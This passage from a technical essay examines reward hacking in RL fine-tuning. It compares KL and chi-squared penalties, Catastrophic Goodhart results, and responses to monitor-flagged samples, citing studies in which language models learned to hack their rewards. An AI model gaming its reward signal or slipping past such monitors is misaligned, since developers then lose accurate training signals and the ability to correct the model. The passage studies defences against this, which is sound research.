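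Restoring the KL penalty for every sample would not reliably prevent collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the optimal policy under such a penalty often has little variety. By the ratio formula, two outputs with equal scores keep the reference model's preference between them, while a small $\beta$ magnifies slight differences in score. With $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as common, an output that scores 0.1 higher than another becomes about $10^{43}$ times as likely.

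A rare, high-scoring image and a common, lower-scoring one become equally likely at one value of $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.04$, an image that the reference model makes a tenth as often as another must score 0.092 higher to be equally likely. Lowering $\beta$ favours the higher-scoring image and raising it does the reverse, so adjusting $\beta$ may simply replace one dominant image with another.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to output "1" or "2", with the same reward for both. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs settled on one answer, usually "1", which the original model already preferred. The optimal policy would have kept the original model's proportions of the two answers, so the path of training must explain why some runs settled on "2", as the analysis by Sinha and colleagues would suggest.

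Their remedy, called MARA, changes the reward of every sample that scores above a threshold. It picks one good sample $z$ as an anchor, the one the reference model is most likely to produce, and gives every other good sample $y$ the reward

$$\tilde R(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big).$$

The added term cancels the reference model's preference, so all good samples are equally likely at the optimum. Many MARA runs produced "1" and "2" almost equally often. MARA also scored higher than GRPO on creative questions, as measured by a reward model not used in training. However, MARA relies on the proxy to identify good samples and gives the largest bonus to those the reference model rarely produces. A ruined image with a high OCR score could receive such a bonus. A developer worried about reward hacking would need to exclude flagged images before applying the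 bonus.

### When scores have heavy tails

Like the uniform formula, the gated one grows exponentially with the proxy score, so both penalties may be too weak if a few samples have enormous spurious scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give exact conditions under which a KL penalty fails. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and examine how quickly large values become rare in the reference model's output. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-ct}$.

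If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite average, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under the policy must approach its average under the reference model as the divergence shrinks. The policy can therefore score very high on the proxy with almost no improvement in true reward. This holds even if the proxy's error is not independent of the true reward.

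The proof modifies the reference model so that scores above a high threshold $t$ occur with probability $c/t$, for some constant $c$, while its behaviour otherwise stays almost unchanged. This raises the average score by at least about $c$. Suppose the reference model's scores exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, which is a heavy tail. Making scores above 1,000 occur once in 1,000 samples then raises the average by more than 1, with a KL divergence of 0.013. If scores exceeded $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, the same change would produce a divergence of 0.99. As the threshold rises further, the divergence approaches zero in the heavy-tailed case but not in the exponential one.

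Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They also prove that the optimal policy's true reward rises without limit as the penalty weakens if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

To see which case applies in practice, they tested two language reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, which is light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was so unlikely to write it that a policy using it 1% of the time would have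 a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so more extreme scores may exist.

OCR and GenEval rewards never exceed 1, so they cannot be heavy-tailed. This rules out catastrophic Goodhart in GARDO's main experiments, but not ordinary reward hacking. With $\beta = 0.04$, the gated formula would still allow a flagged image scoring 1 to become about 26 billion times as common if the best image that didn't exploit the reward scored 0.

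Kwa and colleagues suspect that overoptimisation usually happens because a scorer's errors depend on the quality of the output. If a scorer overrates only mediocre outputs, the ones it overrates will get the highest scores, even when its errors average zero at every level of quality. OCR makes a similar error when it gives a ruined shopfront the maximum score, and light tails don't prevent this.

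### A penalty that grows faster than KL

Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} - 1\right].$$

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas chi-squared averages the ratio itself. If a ruined image goes from 0.01% of the output to 10%, a thousandfold increase, it adds 0.69 to the KL divergence and 100 to the chi-squared divergence. Chi-squared is far more sensitive to outputs that were rare before training, which are the ones the proxy is least likely to be reliable on.

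Their theorem also shows how strong the penalty should be. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the reference model's output, and let $\Delta\tilde J$ and $\Delta J$ be the policy's gains in proxy and true reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference model. If the policy produces only outputs that the reference model could also produce, then

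$$\Delta J \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta \tilde J - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have risen. A proxy that correlates strongly with the true reward needs little restraint. When the right-hand side is negative, the guarantee does not establish whether the true reward rose or fell. Using the guarantee also requires an estimate of $r$.

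Chi-squared could also replace KL inside a gate. If each flagged image paid $\lambda(\pi(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x) - 1)$, the same reasoning as before would give

$$\pi(x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\tilde R(x) - R^*}{\lambda}\right)$$

for flagged images, or zero if the expression is negative. The probability now rises in a straight line with the score, not exponentially. The table shows how many times as common a flagged image becomes relative to the reference model, while the flagged total stays below 1.

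| Lead over the best honest score | KL, $\beta = 0.04$ | Chi-squared, $\lambda = 0.04$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 1.75 |
| 0.2 | 55 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 99,000 | 6.75 |

An image generator would get this benefit only if the chi-squared penalty were computed on finished images. Applying it to each denoising step would change little, because for the Gaussian steps that Flow-GRPO uses, the chi-squared divergence equals $e^{2D_{\text{KL}}} - 1$, which is almost exactly $2D_{\text{KL}}$ when $D_{\text{KL}}$ is small. At the KL loss of 0.0001 that triggers a GARDO reset, a chi-squared penalty on each step would act like a KL penalty with twice the coefficient.

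Laidlaw and colleagues tested chi-squared and KL penalties in RLHF, using a large reward model as the true reward. The median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the median to 9.16. Both penalties prevented this collapse, and the gap between them was small compared with the variation among the KL runs. Chi-squared worked well over a wider range of coefficients, which may matter more to a developer who cannot measure the true reward.

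Laidlaw and colleagues got a larger improvement by penalising differences in how often the two policies reach each situation, rather than differences in their actions there, as the usual penalty does. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time acted much like the original, but its patients ended up with dangerous glucose levels. Penalising differences in actions with KL gave a true reward of −73,400, slightly worse than the original policy's −72,600. Penalising differences in how often situations were reached gave −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with chi-squared. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

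Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that the chi-squared method gives only a weak guarantee in the worst case. They consider every true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy and train the policy against the least favourable one. After rescaling the proxy to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference model, the objective becomes

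$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R] - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]^2}.$$

Subtracting the squared proxy gain limits the penalty to drift beyond the amount needed to achieve that gain. Relative to the proxy reward, the penalty is also stronger when the correlation is weak. At $r = 0.5$, its coefficient is 1.73, compared with 0.87 in the original method of Laidlaw and colleagues. Across five environments, this approach had better worst-case rewards than the original. Neither paper tested image generators.

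### Other ways to respond to a flag

If detection is perfect, lowering the reward works better than any of these penalties. Once a deduction brings a ruined image's reward below the best honest image's, the optimal policy never produces the ruined image. The earlier batch of ten shop signs shows the effect on a single GRPO update. In that batch, image A has perfect lettering on a ruined picture, and image B is a good photograph with one wrong letter.

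| Response to A | A's advantage | B's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | 1.29, opposed by the penalty | 1.04 |
| Deduct 0.2 from A's reward | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| Deduct 1.0 from A's reward | −2.25 | 1.12 |
| Drop A from the group | none | 1.24 |

The KL penalty is the only response to a flag that leaves A ahead of B. It also has no effect immediately after a reset, whereas a deduction takes effect from the first update.

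Experiments with language models support deducting reward from flagged samples when the detector is good. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to hack its reward, and subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for each detected hack. Hacking fell below 20%, the true reward recovered, and larger deductions worked better than smaller ones. Special prompts suppressed hacking faster but preserved performance on the real task less well. Removing hacked examples from the data before RL kept hacking near zero throughout. All these methods relied on some access to the true reward or some knowledge of which samples were hacks, and GARDO has neither.

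*IR³* (2026) compared KL regularisation with a method that identifies the features behind reward hacking and suppresses them. KL regularisation reduced the gap between proxy and true reward from 1.86 to 1.42, while the targeted method reduced it to 0.41. This result favours targeted correction over a KL penalty applied to every sample, but it does not show how a gated penalty would compare.

Dropping a flagged sample is a milder response. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes removing flagged answers from the advantage calculation and the reward update but keeping their KL loss. In GARDO, this would remove the spurious reward's effect on the update while still pulling the model towards the reference model. Dropping too many samples distorts training, because the rest can get large advantages from small differences in score.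 If only two images in a group remain and their scores differ at all, GRPO gives them advantages of 1 and −1. This would rarely be a problem in GARDO, which flags only two or three images in 24.

The best response to a flagged sample changes when the detector makes mistakes. The same paper sets its threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers, and by default it deducts as much as a correct answer earns. As a compromise, it also describes a deduction proportional to the detector's score, so that doubtful cases lose less. At a 5% error rate, a group of 24 sound images would contain about one false alarm. A large deduction would push the policy away from that good image, as the minimum rule can. Dropping the image would waste a useful example, while a KL penalty would only slow learning from it. GARDO's mild response is therefore easier to defend because its detector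 is unreliable.

Asking a person is the only response that adds new information about the image, but doing so for every flag would be expensive. With one prompt and two or three flags per step, a 600-step run would require 1,200 to 1,800 judgements, and real runs use more prompts. A one-off check of a few hundred images would be affordable, and it would estimate the gate's error rate, which would help the developer decide whether to penalise, drop or mark down flagged images.
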